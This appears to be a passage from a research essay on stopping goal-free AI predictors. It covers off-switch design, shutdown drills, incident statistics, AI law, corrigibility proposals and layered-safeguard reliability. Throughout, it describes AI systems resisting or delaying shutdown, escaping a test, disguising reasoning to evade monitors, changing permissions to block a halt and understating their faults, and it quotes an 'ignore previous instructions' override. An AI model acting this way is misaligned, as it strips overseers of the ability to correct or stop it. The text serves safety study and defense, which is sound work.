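The example also shows a weakness in how the guardrail compares a proposal's risk with the risk of doing nothing. Suppose the agent proposes an adjustment that leaves a 9 percent risk of a blackout over the next 20 minutes. Doing nothing carries a 9.5 percent risk, so the guardrail clears the proposal. But if dispatchers were already in control, the risk might be only 0.1 percent. Relative to that fallback, the proposal raises the log-odds of a blackout by 4.6, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it. Designers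 of such systems should therefore measure risk against the best available fallback instead of against inaction.

The safety theorem has the same limitation, because its baseline is a system that refuses every question. Suppose the designers allow the log-odds of harm to rise by 0.5 above that baseline. If the risk with constant refusal is 0.1 percent, a Predictor can raise it to about 0.16 percent and still count as safe. If the baseline risk is 30 percent, a Predictor that raises it to 41 percent also counts as safe.

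Other fields have looked for ways to prepare a fallback. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) discusses handing control to specialized risk-reducing systems after a shutdown, as in driving, and says the main difficulty is implementing this reliably. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends circuit breakers for power grids, stock markets and supply chains to keep a failure in one part from spreading. These would help in the grid example whether the agent was malicious, mistaken or suddenly absent.

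### Keeping the switch independent of the Predictor

As an extra check, developers can have the scaffold query the Predictor every hour for the probability that the system has a serious fault, and shut the system down if that probability is too high. They shouldn't rely on this check, because the Predictor can share the fault. In the grid example, the error that led the guardrail to approve dangerous adjustments would also lead the Predictor to give a low probability that the guardrail was faulty. Measurements such as line temperatures, patient deaths or customer complaints should trigger the shutdown, and people should set the thresholds before the system goes into use.

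The off-switch has to act on the scaffold, the servers or the passwords, rather than send the system a command to stop as text. *Can We Stop Malicious AI* (2025) studies "external" kill switches for agents, which work only through what an agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, so anyone who controls this material can use one. Such a switch would probably have no effect on a Predictor, because the rewriting step turns "stop now" into a record that somebody wrote "stop now", just as it turns an attacker's "ignore previous instructions" into a record of what the attacker wrote. The design's protection against manipulation therefore also blocks requests from people who mean well.

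Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorization. Such a switch works even if nobody notices a fault, which makes it useful for copies that operators have lost track of. On the power grid, though, a missed renewal would cause the abrupt shutdown that the engineers were trying to avoid, so the renewal system would need to warn dispatchers early enough for them to take over.

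The switch also needs protection from outsiders. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to *The Law of Stop*, they discovered the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### Rehearsing the stop

People may not use a switch even when it works and the rules require them to. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although they are supposed to abandon all of them. The Boston case suggests reminders can help. After the man's death, the transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Reminders cost little, though one rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

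Drills also help dispatchers take over faster. If practice cut their preparation time from 20 minutes to 5, the risk from shutting down everything at once would fall from 9.5 percent to about 2.5 percent. In a full drill, the staff would switch off the system without notice at a quiet time, record how long the dispatchers took to take over, and confirm that every copy on the list had stopped. They would also restart the system from its stored state, since operators who doubt they can restore it will hesitate to turn it off.

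*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies testing emergency procedures against both human error and deliberate exploitation as a remaining difficulty. A drill can measure how quickly staff respond to a known alarm, but a real fault may begin with ambiguous complaints, so some exercises should leave staff to work out for themselves that something is wrong.

### How switches fail when nothing resists

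Perez studied how often people manage to stop harmful AI in practice. Two language models from rival companies independently classified 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and he settled their disagreements partly by fixed rules and partly by his own judgment. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of the incidents:

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 |
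| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority for it | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technical means did not exist | 126 |

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted interruption. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

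The database contains mostly harms that became public, so these figures miss many quiet and successful stops. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which the two models agreed, chosen for their difficulty or seriousness, and changed 5 of the classifications. He also classified most deepfakes in advance as legal failures, which raises the count for that category. The data end in May 2026, two months before agents escaped from an OpenAI test, and probably understate resistance by the newest agents. But for a system that isn't expected to resist, the more relevant finding is that hundreds of harmful systems kept running without resisting anyone. When the harm was physical or the system was agentic, the missing element was usually a technical means of stopping it, so developers of a guardrail for machines cannot assume a switch will already exist.

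Dependence on the system can also make a working switch too disruptive to use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that an AI process may support essential services or produce results that other people and systems have already acted on, and that switching off the original machine may not stop the wider process. A good Predictor makes dependence more likely. If a hospital relies on it for ten years without trouble, fewer nurses will remember how to manage without it. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service during an AI outage, such as enough to triage patients or authorize payments.

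People often lose time working out which system is at fault before they can switch it off. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stopped an intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. A faulty Predictor could take longer to identify, because its errors may be spread over many customers and look like bad luck.

Once copies leave the developer's control, stopping them depends on other people's cooperation. The Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, and a voluntary coalition of security companies and internet registries worked to contain it. One participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A developer that publishes a Predictor's weights and later finds a fault will also have to rely on others to stop running the copies.

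Commercial pressure can keep a faulty system running even if the developer controls every copy. Perez observes that whoever profits from a system may have no incentive to interrupt it, though his data don't show how many of the 340 unused stops had this cause. A vendor that owes customers refunds for every hour of downtime will want more proof before stopping a guardrail, and "it has no goals and would not deceive us" could become an excuse for waiting. Contracts can reduce this pressure by exempting safety stops from penalties.

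### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to let a human overseer halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The classification depends on a system's use, not on whether it has goals, so a Scientist AI guardrail that served as a safety component of a power grid would probably count as high-risk. The Act does not define a safe state, so a provider could not tell from it whether a button that froze the grid agent at once would be acceptable.

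The AI Act's original starting dates were August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include power supply, and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight under Article 14 among the duties affected. Under the proposal, the rules would apply no later than December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for products, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The proposal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, so developers need to check which timetable is in force.

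*The Law of Stop* identifies a wider gap between the duty to build an off-switch and the power to use it. Under the EU AI Act, a company using a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but no public authority can switch it off directly. Authorities can order companies to withdraw systems from the market, and the Commission can do the same for general-purpose models. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contained a binding requirement to stop anything, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam covered a system in operation.

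US measures mostly require reports or remain proposals:

| Measure | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents | Enacted in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | A similar duty to report | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers would have needed the ability to shut down a model and all versions under their control | Vetoed in September 2024 |
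| Executive Order 14,409 | Sets up voluntary government access to models before release and disclaims mandatory approval | Issued in June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers would have to be able to shut systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it after a defined incident | Introduced in the House in July 2026, not enacted |

The incidents that developers must report under the state laws include a model using deception to undermine its developer's controls. A mistake by a goal-free Predictor that involved no deception would not fit that category, even if it caused as much damage. The Kill Switch Act comes closer to what such a system needs. It would require developers to preserve the weights and records when authorities order a stop, and would have the Secretary consider a move to backup systems. SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown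 could disrupt critical infrastructure. Neither bill specifies the sequence for shutting things down, which made most of the difference in the grid example.

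## Choosing incentive-level safeguards for a system meant to have no goals

An off-switch and a rehearsed shutdown plan will stop a Predictor that fails without resisting. They may not be enough if an audit has missed a goal, or if the Predictor acquires one in later training. A cautious builder might want a second incentive-level safeguard, so that the system would have no reason to resist even if it came to prefer some outcomes. Corrigibility researchers have proposed several, but designed them for agents. Before borrowing one, a builder needs to know whether it assumes the system has preferences, whether developers can install it without rewarding outcomes, and whether it would still work if goals appeared later.

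### Making an agent neutral about its running time

Elliott Thornley's proposal looks most like a backstop, because it should work even when the agent's goals are bad. Most developers plan to rely first on training an agent to do what people want, and second on training it to dislike resisting shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that both could fail because they depend on complicated human preferences. For example, it is fine for an agent to avoid shutdown by satisfying its user, but not by manipulating them. He looks for a simpler property that could serve as a "third line of defence".

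An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between trajectories of equal length and none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is the agent's whole life up to its shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A POST agent that likes paperclips would always choose a short trajectory with five paperclips over an equally short one with four, but it would choose at random between a short trajectory with four and a long one with 400.

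It would be bad if an agent chose at random whether to resist shutdown. But Thornley points out that a capable agent in the real world is never certain when it will be shut down, so it chooses between lotteries rather than certain outcomes. In his example, people want to switch off a paperclip-making agent after its first step. If the agent resists, an early shutdown becomes less likely, but it gives up the paperclip it would have made in that step.

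| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A POST agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it has no reason to make the long one more likely. It compares its choices separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives more paperclips whether the shutdown comes early or late, so the agent always allows it.

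This reasoning needs one more assumption, which Thornley illustrates with an ice cream shop. If a wheel picks your free flavor and you have no preference among the flavors on it, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley expects capable agents to behave the same way, since using resources on a change they don't care about leaves less for their goals. He proves that a POST agent with this trait never gives up resources to shift probability between lengths of life. It therefore won't resist shutdown if resisting uses up resources, which he thinks is nearly always the case, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power.

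The same indifference makes the agent reckless. Suppose it wants to increase its user's bank balance and can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it steals, there is a 99 percent chance that people shut it down before it can earn another $100. If it works honestly, the chance is 1 percent. Honest work brings $100 on average and theft brings $3, but the agent steals because theft brings $1 more whether shutdown comes early ($2 against $1) or late ($102 against $101). Thornley replies that people can switch the agent off, since it won't resist, and retrain it to avoid theft. This works for harms that people notice and can repair, but a single irreversible act would be enough to make it fail.

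Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. In his example, an agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that extends its game from two steps to five. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Thornley would answer that this happens only when the agent is certain how long each option will last. When it faces lotteries over how long it will run, it can still make long-term investments, as a person would if they were sure that nothing could change their risk of dying at each moment. But it won't give up anything to stay on, even when staying on would help its user. This would be a minor drawback for a Predictor, since nobody wants it to protect its own running time.

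### What tests on trained models have found

To train neutrality, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of life. The agent repeatedly plays a small grid game in which it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Its reward in a given run is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

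Here *c* is the value of the coins the agent collects, *m* is the most it could have collected in a life of that length, *i* is the number of the current run, *a* is how often it has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. If it collects every available coin in the third, its reward is 0.9 for another long life and 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability one half and then collect all the coins it can.

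The first test used very simple agents in a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for an even split. Agents trained to be neutral scored 0.75 and 0.77 with two training algorithms, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also collected 74 percent of the coins available in the time they had, compared with 67 and 64 percent for the ordinary agents. The researchers had not expected this and suggest that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from memorizing the training grids.

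They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it 100 scenarios in which it could get a higher expected score by influencing a human overseer. Training cut how often it did so from 91 to 47 percent. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a larger test, in which the researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts where the length of each life was certain. They then tested the models on 500 prompts where they could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely.

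| Model | Probability of paying to delay shutdown, before training | After | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

Training on certain lifetimes carried over to uncertain ones, as Thornley's theory predicts. The remaining 30 and 23 percent still matter because the theory requires zero. A model that picks its answers at random according to these probabilities would give something up to delay shutdown in about a quarter of cases. In one control, delaying shutdown was better at every length, so a neutral agent should have done it. Qwen did, but Llama had become reluctant even then. Its training had taught it to avoid anything that affects shutdown, which was broader than intended. The models were also only answering written questions, with nothing at stake, and the researchers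 have not yet tested the method on agents that use tools.

Ordinary instruction-following already achieves some of this. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserted shutdown requests into agents' tasks. On a set of programming tasks, 15 of 19 models failed to comply with direct requests to stop in 10 percent of runs or fewer. Notices of a scheduled shutdown were less effective. Among seven models, the average failure rate was 6 percent in one set of runs and 23 percent in another, where individual models ranged from 2 to 49 percent. This compliance depends on a model noticing the request and prioritizing it, so it offers little protection against a model with a strong reason to stay on.

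### Changing what the agent aims at

Other researchers leave the length of life alone and alter the goal itself. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from almost any goal and builds a version of it that accepts changes. Her example is an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target. One tile on the way may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the route blocks such requests. The method has four steps:

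1. Give the agent the option of refusing any update at no cost. A detour to the button is then a waste of time.
2. For each action, estimate how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
3. Pay the agent that estimate at once, before it carries out the action, and give it no reason to care about later rewards.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

With invented numbers and a bonus of 0.1, the values might be:

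| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the blocking button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the blocking button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and shuts down if anyone asks. Hudson proves that, up to the first request, it performs as well as the original agent. The proof does not cover goals that include their own survival as an end in itself. The transformation also gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates if doing so has no downside for the agent at all, so Hudson advises developers to make disrupting the update system at least slightly disadvantageous to it. In grid experiments, the transformation produced the intended behavior. She also applied it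 to language models, through the prompt alone, and reports a drastic fall in how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

Hudson also criticizes Thornley's method because a neutral agent gives full weight to the case in which it survives a shutdown command, even if that is very unlikely. The agent might therefore sacrifice a lot to do well in that case, which is another form of the recklessness in the theft example.

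*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Aran Nayebi, 2025) proposes replacing a single goal with five scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects on the world, and doing the task. No gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if each score is either 0 or 1 and the weights are 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, an agent that could finish its task only by disabling the switch would lose 1,000 to gain 1. Failing to defer would lose 10,000, more than the 1,111 available from all the lower scores combined. The difficulty is getting a trained network to act on these scores and not on something that only matched them during training.

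The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson instead propose an AI whose final goal is to be shut down, and which does useful work only because people will switch it off in return. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists this among the rival proposals, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) suggested that agents which prefer being shut down would probably do limited damage. If such an agent escaped its developers' control, it would probably turn itself off. But it may find an easier way to get shut down than doing the work, such as threatening harm, a danger Soares and colleagues warned about in 2015.

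In a series of posts from 2024, Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal. The agent would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and aim to keep particular people able to find and fix its flaws, which is a much broader aim than Thornley's. Harms argued that an almost corrigible agent would tend to get corrected, because it would help its developers notice the remaining fault. Any further goal, even human welfare, could give it a reason to resist people who seemed to be making a mistake.

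The five methods compare as follows for a builder who wants a Predictor without goals:

| Method | Does it presuppose preferences? | Can developers install it without rewarding outcomes? | Would it still work if goals appeared later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality about running time (Thornley) | Yes, between lives of equal length | Not with the reward tested so far; yes, as a rule in a planner | Yes, if the neutrality survives whatever produced the goals |
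| Goal transformation (Hudson) | Yes, it needs a goal to transform | Yes, through a prompt or a planner's code | Only if people identify the new goal and transform that too |
| Ranked values (Nayebi) | Yes, the scores are preferences | Only as rules in a planner | Only if the network still obeys the ranking |
| Shutdown-seeking (Goldstein and Robinson) | Yes, for being off | No | Only if the wish to be off outweighs the new goal |
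| Corrigibility as the only target (Harms) | Yes, for being correctable | No | Perhaps, if the agent reports the change before it takes hold |

Thornley's method does best on the last question because it does not depend on what the agent wants. But a Predictor without goals already has no preference between a short life and a long one. It lacks the other half of POST, preferences between lives of equal length, and adding those would make it an agent. Its indifference is also weak evidence of how it would behave if goals appeared, since the new goals might favor a longer life. Harms's proposal and Goldstein and Robinson's both give the system a goal, so they are not really backstops for a goal-free system. A developer would have to choose between them and goal-free design.

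### How shutdown training could damage a Predictor

Bengio and colleagues write that their requirements exclude reinforcement learning that creates "a preference for future states of the world", which includes preferences for harmless states. Being off after a shutdown request is such a state, so rewarding a Predictor for it would break the rule, even though the reward is meant to make the system safer. This conflict is an inference, as Bengio and colleagues do not apply the rule to corrigibility training, and the five methods' designers do not appear to discuss how their methods would affect a Predictor.

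Training the Predictor to accept shutdown does its clearest damage to the Predictor's answers. An agent can accept shutdown by not interfering when people press the button, but the Predictor can only output probabilities, so the training achieves nothing unless it changes them.

Suppose operators switch the Predictor off if it reports at least a 50 percent chance of a serious fault, and the evidence supports 20 percent. Under log loss, the honest answer has an expected penalty of 0.50 and an answer of 50 percent has one of 0.69, so training favors the honest answer. Now suppose the developers subtract 0.30 from the penalty whenever the Predictor shuts down without trouble. An answer of 50 percent then has a penalty of 0.39, so training favors a false alarm. A bonus for shutting down, which a shutdown-seeking Predictor would have by design, would distort the answer in the same way as a bonus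 for staying in service, because both make the answer depend on what people do with it.

Neutrality training would do a different kind of damage by making the Predictor less accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a 70 percent chance of a fault, and developers reward the Predictor less each time it repeats a running time. It can vary its running time only by varying its answer, so it would learn to answer 70 percent in half of the runs and, say, 40 percent in the other half. Its average penalty for inaccuracy would rise from 0.61 to 0.70, and half of its answers would falsely reassure operators.

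Thornley's definition of preference also gives the wrong result here. A Predictor that always reports 70 percent, and so always gets switched off, counts as preferring to be off because it never does anything else, when in fact it is reporting what the evidence shows. Thornley says he uses "preference" only as shorthand for behavior, which is reasonable for an agent that chooses between courses of action. But a developer who used his test on a Predictor would mistake honest reporting for a preference and train it away.

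To earn a reward for accepting shutdown, a network has to work out how people will respond to its answers and adjust them accordingly. A Predictor that wanted to hide a fault could use the same skill, and without the reward, training gives the network no incentive to use it. The safety theorem requires training not to favor dangerous Predictors, and a defender of shutdown training could argue that the rule is too strict because the reward should lower C_bad, the factor by which training multiplies their share. That may be true of Predictors whose danger lies in resisting shutdown. But adding a signal tied to consequences would also undercut the argument that C_bad is small, so the developer would need other evidence for it.

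Nobody appears to have gathered such evidence, though an experiment is feasible. Researchers could train several small Predictors on the same data, give half of them neutrality training, and compare their penalties on questions about harm. They could then ask both groups about faults in their own systems, varying only whether a high answer would lead to shutdown. Given the Llama result, it would also be worth checking for side effects on questions that have little to do with shutdown. The size of the damage is unknown until someone runs this test, but its direction is clear when the reward depends on whether operators switch the system off.

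### Putting the safeguard elsewhere

One alternative is to write the safeguard into the scaffold. The planner that was moving a company's records chose to change the permissions, so that operators couldn't halt it for a review, because it looked only at the overall chance of success. The scaffold could instead ask the Predictor how likely each plan is to succeed if the halt happens and if it doesn't. These invented numbers match the earlier example:

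| Plan | Chance of a halt | Success if halted | Success if not halted | Overall chance of success | Score if every plan has a 30% chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 30% | 29% | 99% | 78% | 78% |
| Ask operators to postpone the review | 12% | 28% | 98% | 90% | 77% |
| Change the permissions | 1% | 27% | 98% | 97% | 77% |

Changing the permissions takes a little time, so it does slightly worse than normal work whether or not a halt occurs. It raises the overall chance of success only by making a halt less likely. If the planner treats the chance of a halt as 30 percent whatever it does, it gains nothing from interfering and works normally. This approach is close to an extension of Thornley's rule, under which an agent behaves as if it could not affect when it will be shut down. Hudson's method also favors normal work, because the planner would rank the plans by their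 success if not halted and then obey any halt.

The Predictor's training does not change in either case. It answers ordinary questions about plans, and an auditor can read the rule in the code. This makes the scaffold the natural place for a safeguard against a goal that someone builds into the planner. A safeguard there gives little protection against a goal inside the Predictor, since a Predictor with a goal of reducing halts could give false numbers. The rules also have faults. A planner that uses Hudson's ranking ignores the chance of a halt and might leave records half-moved at ten o'clock. The designers would have to list that as a harm for the guardrail to check.

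Normal work wins by only about one percentage point in this example, so a Predictor with errors of two points could reverse the choice. Thornley suggests making resistance less attractive, for example by training even a patchy dislike of it into the agent or promising to stop cooperating with agents that resist. In a scaffold, the designers could subtract a fixed amount from the score of any plan that touches permissions, logs or the off-switch. That list will miss routes that nobody thought of, but the comparison by running time would still be a second check on those.

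A developer could also train neutrality into agents that use the Predictor, rather than into the Predictor itself. Such agents have goals, so the methods apply as their designers intended. If the agent and the Predictor are separate networks, the developer can reward outcomes without affecting the Predictor's training. Bengio's planned agentic Scientist AI, however, would use one network for both jobs, so a reward for accepting shutdown would alter the numbers that the guardrail relies on. A possible compromise is to keep a frozen copy of the original Predictor as the guardrail. The reward would not affect that copy's answers, but the agent might learn to exploit the copy's mistakes, which is the problem that led Bengio to prefer a single network.

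The choice is different for LawZero's first guardrails, which the theorem probably won't cover because they will start from existing language models. Shutdown training would not void any guarantee in that case, and it might correct habits those models have absorbed, such as protecting other AI systems. A cautious developer would first try Hudson's method in the prompt, which leaves the network unchanged, and use reward-based training only if the guardrail still resisted shutdown in tests. The developer should also compare the guardrail's harm estimates before and after any training, which could distort them as it could a Predictor's.

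*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, discusses counterfactual oracles, an older approach designed for systems that only make predictions. These oracles predict what would happen if nobody saw their answer. Developers would hide a small random share of the answers until the events had happened, and train the system only on those. An answer that nobody reads can't lead to a shutdown, so this training doesn't reward avoiding or causing one. The method doesn't require the system to have preferences, and it could probably fit Bengio's rule if developers recorded the hidden cases and added them to a later dataset.

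Hiding an oracle's answers would give incomplete protection. People want answers to important questions, so they will rephrase a question whose answer was hidden, and the new answer can then affect the event it predicts. Two companies' oracles can also influence each other, since each may forecast a world in which people have read the other's answer. Rubi and Johannes write that nobody knows how to train an oracle to be more likely to ignore all the effects of its predictions. Hiding answers also wouldn't suit a guardrail, which must deliver its warning in time to block an action.

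The remaining possibility is to hold a trained safeguard in reserve. Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned their language models with a technique that adds a small set of adjustable numbers and leaves the original network unchanged, so engineers can attach or remove the addition. A developer could prepare such an addition for a Predictor, test it on copies that are never released, and record how much it reduces accuracy. The tests would not break Bengio's rule as long as the results don't influence which Predictor the developer releases.

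If an audit did find a goal, though, it would usually be better to withdraw the Predictor and train another, because the probabilities from a network with a known hidden goal can't be trusted even if it allows shutdown. The reserve safeguard would be more useful where people can't do without the system while they replace it, as on the power grid. It might also come too late. Thornley warns that agents may begin working against their developers partway through training, and an agent that already had a goal could act neutral until the training ended. Before relying on the safeguard, the developer should therefore test it on networks in which researchers have planted a goal.

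## Working out how much a backstop adds

Planting goals in test networks, shutdown drills and neutrality training all take time and money, so a developer will want to know how much safety each one adds. Engineers use several safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause disaster, an approach they call defense in depth. They then ask how often all the safeguards fail together.

Say there is a 5 percent chance that a supposedly goal-free Predictor has a harmful goal, and a 10 percent chance that the off-switch fails when people need it. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one. The chance that both fail is

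0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

The switch has cut the risk from one in 20 to one in 200, provided that a Predictor with a goal is no harder to stop than one without. But if it is good at defeating the switch, perhaps by understating its own faults so that nobody presses the switch, the switch might fail 80 percent of the time. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the switch cuts the risk only from one in 20 to one in 25.

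The second number in the multiplication must therefore be the chance that the backstop fails *given that the main property has already failed*. Ordinary drills measure only how often the switch fails when nothing resists it. Thirty drills without a failure would support the claim that this rate is less than about 10 percent. To estimate the 80 percent, testers would need systems with planted goals that try to stay on.

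The 5 percent is also a judgment. If the bound in the safety theorem from Bengio and colleagues were 20 in a million, a backstop against hidden goals would add almost nothing. But the theorem's conditions may not hold for the system that a company actually builds. A 10 percent chance that they don't, multiplied by a 50 percent chance of a harmful goal if they don't, would give the 5 percent. Most of the risk would then come from the chance that the conditions fail, which a tighter bound would not reduce.

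### When one fault breaks several layers

The value of extra layers depends heavily on whether they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 10 percent of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

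*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

Reliability engineers often estimate such failures with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain, β is the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every layer. For two similar layers that each fail with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is about

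β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If *p* is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the terms are 0.005 and 0.002, which add up to 0.007. Independent layers would give 0.0025.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 0.0030 |
| 10% | 0.0070 |
| 30% | 0.0162 |
| 100% | 0.0500 |

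With β at 10 percent, a third similar layer would hardly help, because it would shrink the second term almost to zero but leave the first at 0.005.

Engineers usually choose β using a checklist of what the layers share, such as design, software, staff, procedures and location. One international standard gives 1 to 10 percent for sensors and the devices that carry out a shutdown, and an older checklist goes up to 30 percent. For Scientist AI, β would be high if one small team trained the Predictor, wrote the fault checks and ran the drills. It would be close to 100 percent if the off-switch relied on the Predictor's estimate of its own faults.

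The beta-factor model does not cover a system that disables its own switch. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. Rausand and Lundteigen class such chain reactions as cascading failures, separate from common-cause failures. A Predictor that acquires a goal and then disables its switch also causes a cascading failure. Giving the switch to a different team lowers β but doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to estimate its probability directly.

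### A layer that may be perfect

Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar combination of layers. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) draws on the Sizewell B reactor in Britain, where either of two systems could shut the reactor down. One had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of errors. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

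With A for the complex system and B for the simple one, their argument is

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is flawed)
= P(A fails | B is flawed) × P(B is flawed)
= P(A fails) × P(B is flawed)

The first line assumes, pessimistically, that a flawed B always fails when A does. The last line assumes that A is equally likely to fail on a particular occasion whether or not B is flawed.

Goal-freeness resembles B, since a Predictor either has a harmful goal or doesn't, and the off-switch resembles A. But a harmful goal could make a Predictor defeat its switch, whereas a design flaw in a hard-wired circuit does not make the circuit sabotage the other system. The last line therefore no longer holds, and the developer must stop at the second line, which again gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

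Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for faults common to both layers, such as a misunderstanding about what the whole system must prevent. The total probability of failure is then at most about *C* + P(A fails) × P(B is flawed). They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value of *C* for systems like Sizewell's, which engineers understand much better than Scientist AI. If *C* were 0.01, the total for the off-switch in the favorable case would be 0.015, and even a perfect switch could not bring it below 0.01.

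Uncertainty about the developer causes a further problem. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) note that an assessor's beliefs about the two layers may depend on each other even where the failures themselves do not. For example, an assessor might think a company equally likely to be careful or careless:

| | Harmful goal | Switch fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
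| Careless company | 9% | 18% | 1.62% |
| Average | 5% | 10% | 0.82% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5 percent, but the real figure is 0.82 percent, because a company that is careless about one layer is probably careless about the other.

### What makes a backstop worth having

A backstop may also change how often the main property fails. Let *p* be the chance of a harmful goal without the backstop, *p*′ the chance with it, and *q* the chance that the backstop fails once there is a goal. The backstop reduces the risk from goals only if

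*p*′ × *q* < *p*, or equivalently *p*′ < *p*/*q*

If *p* is 5 percent and *q* is 10 percent, the backstop helps as long as it doesn't raise the chance of a goal above 50 percent. If *q* is 80 percent, the limit is 6.25 percent, so a small increase is enough to make the backstop harmful. A backstop is therefore most useful when it fails for different reasons than the main property does.

To find out which safety techniques meet this condition, Dung and Mai compared how seven techniques hold up in seven circumstances that could defeat them. The cheap methods most companies use, such as training on human ratings, had nearly all the same weaknesses, while Scientist AI had far fewer. Representation engineering, which finds and alters concepts inside a network, was vulnerable only if a model learns early in training to hide its aims or if its good behavior doesn't carry over to new situations.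 Dung and Mai judged Scientist AI safe from both problems, so in theory the two methods complement each other well.

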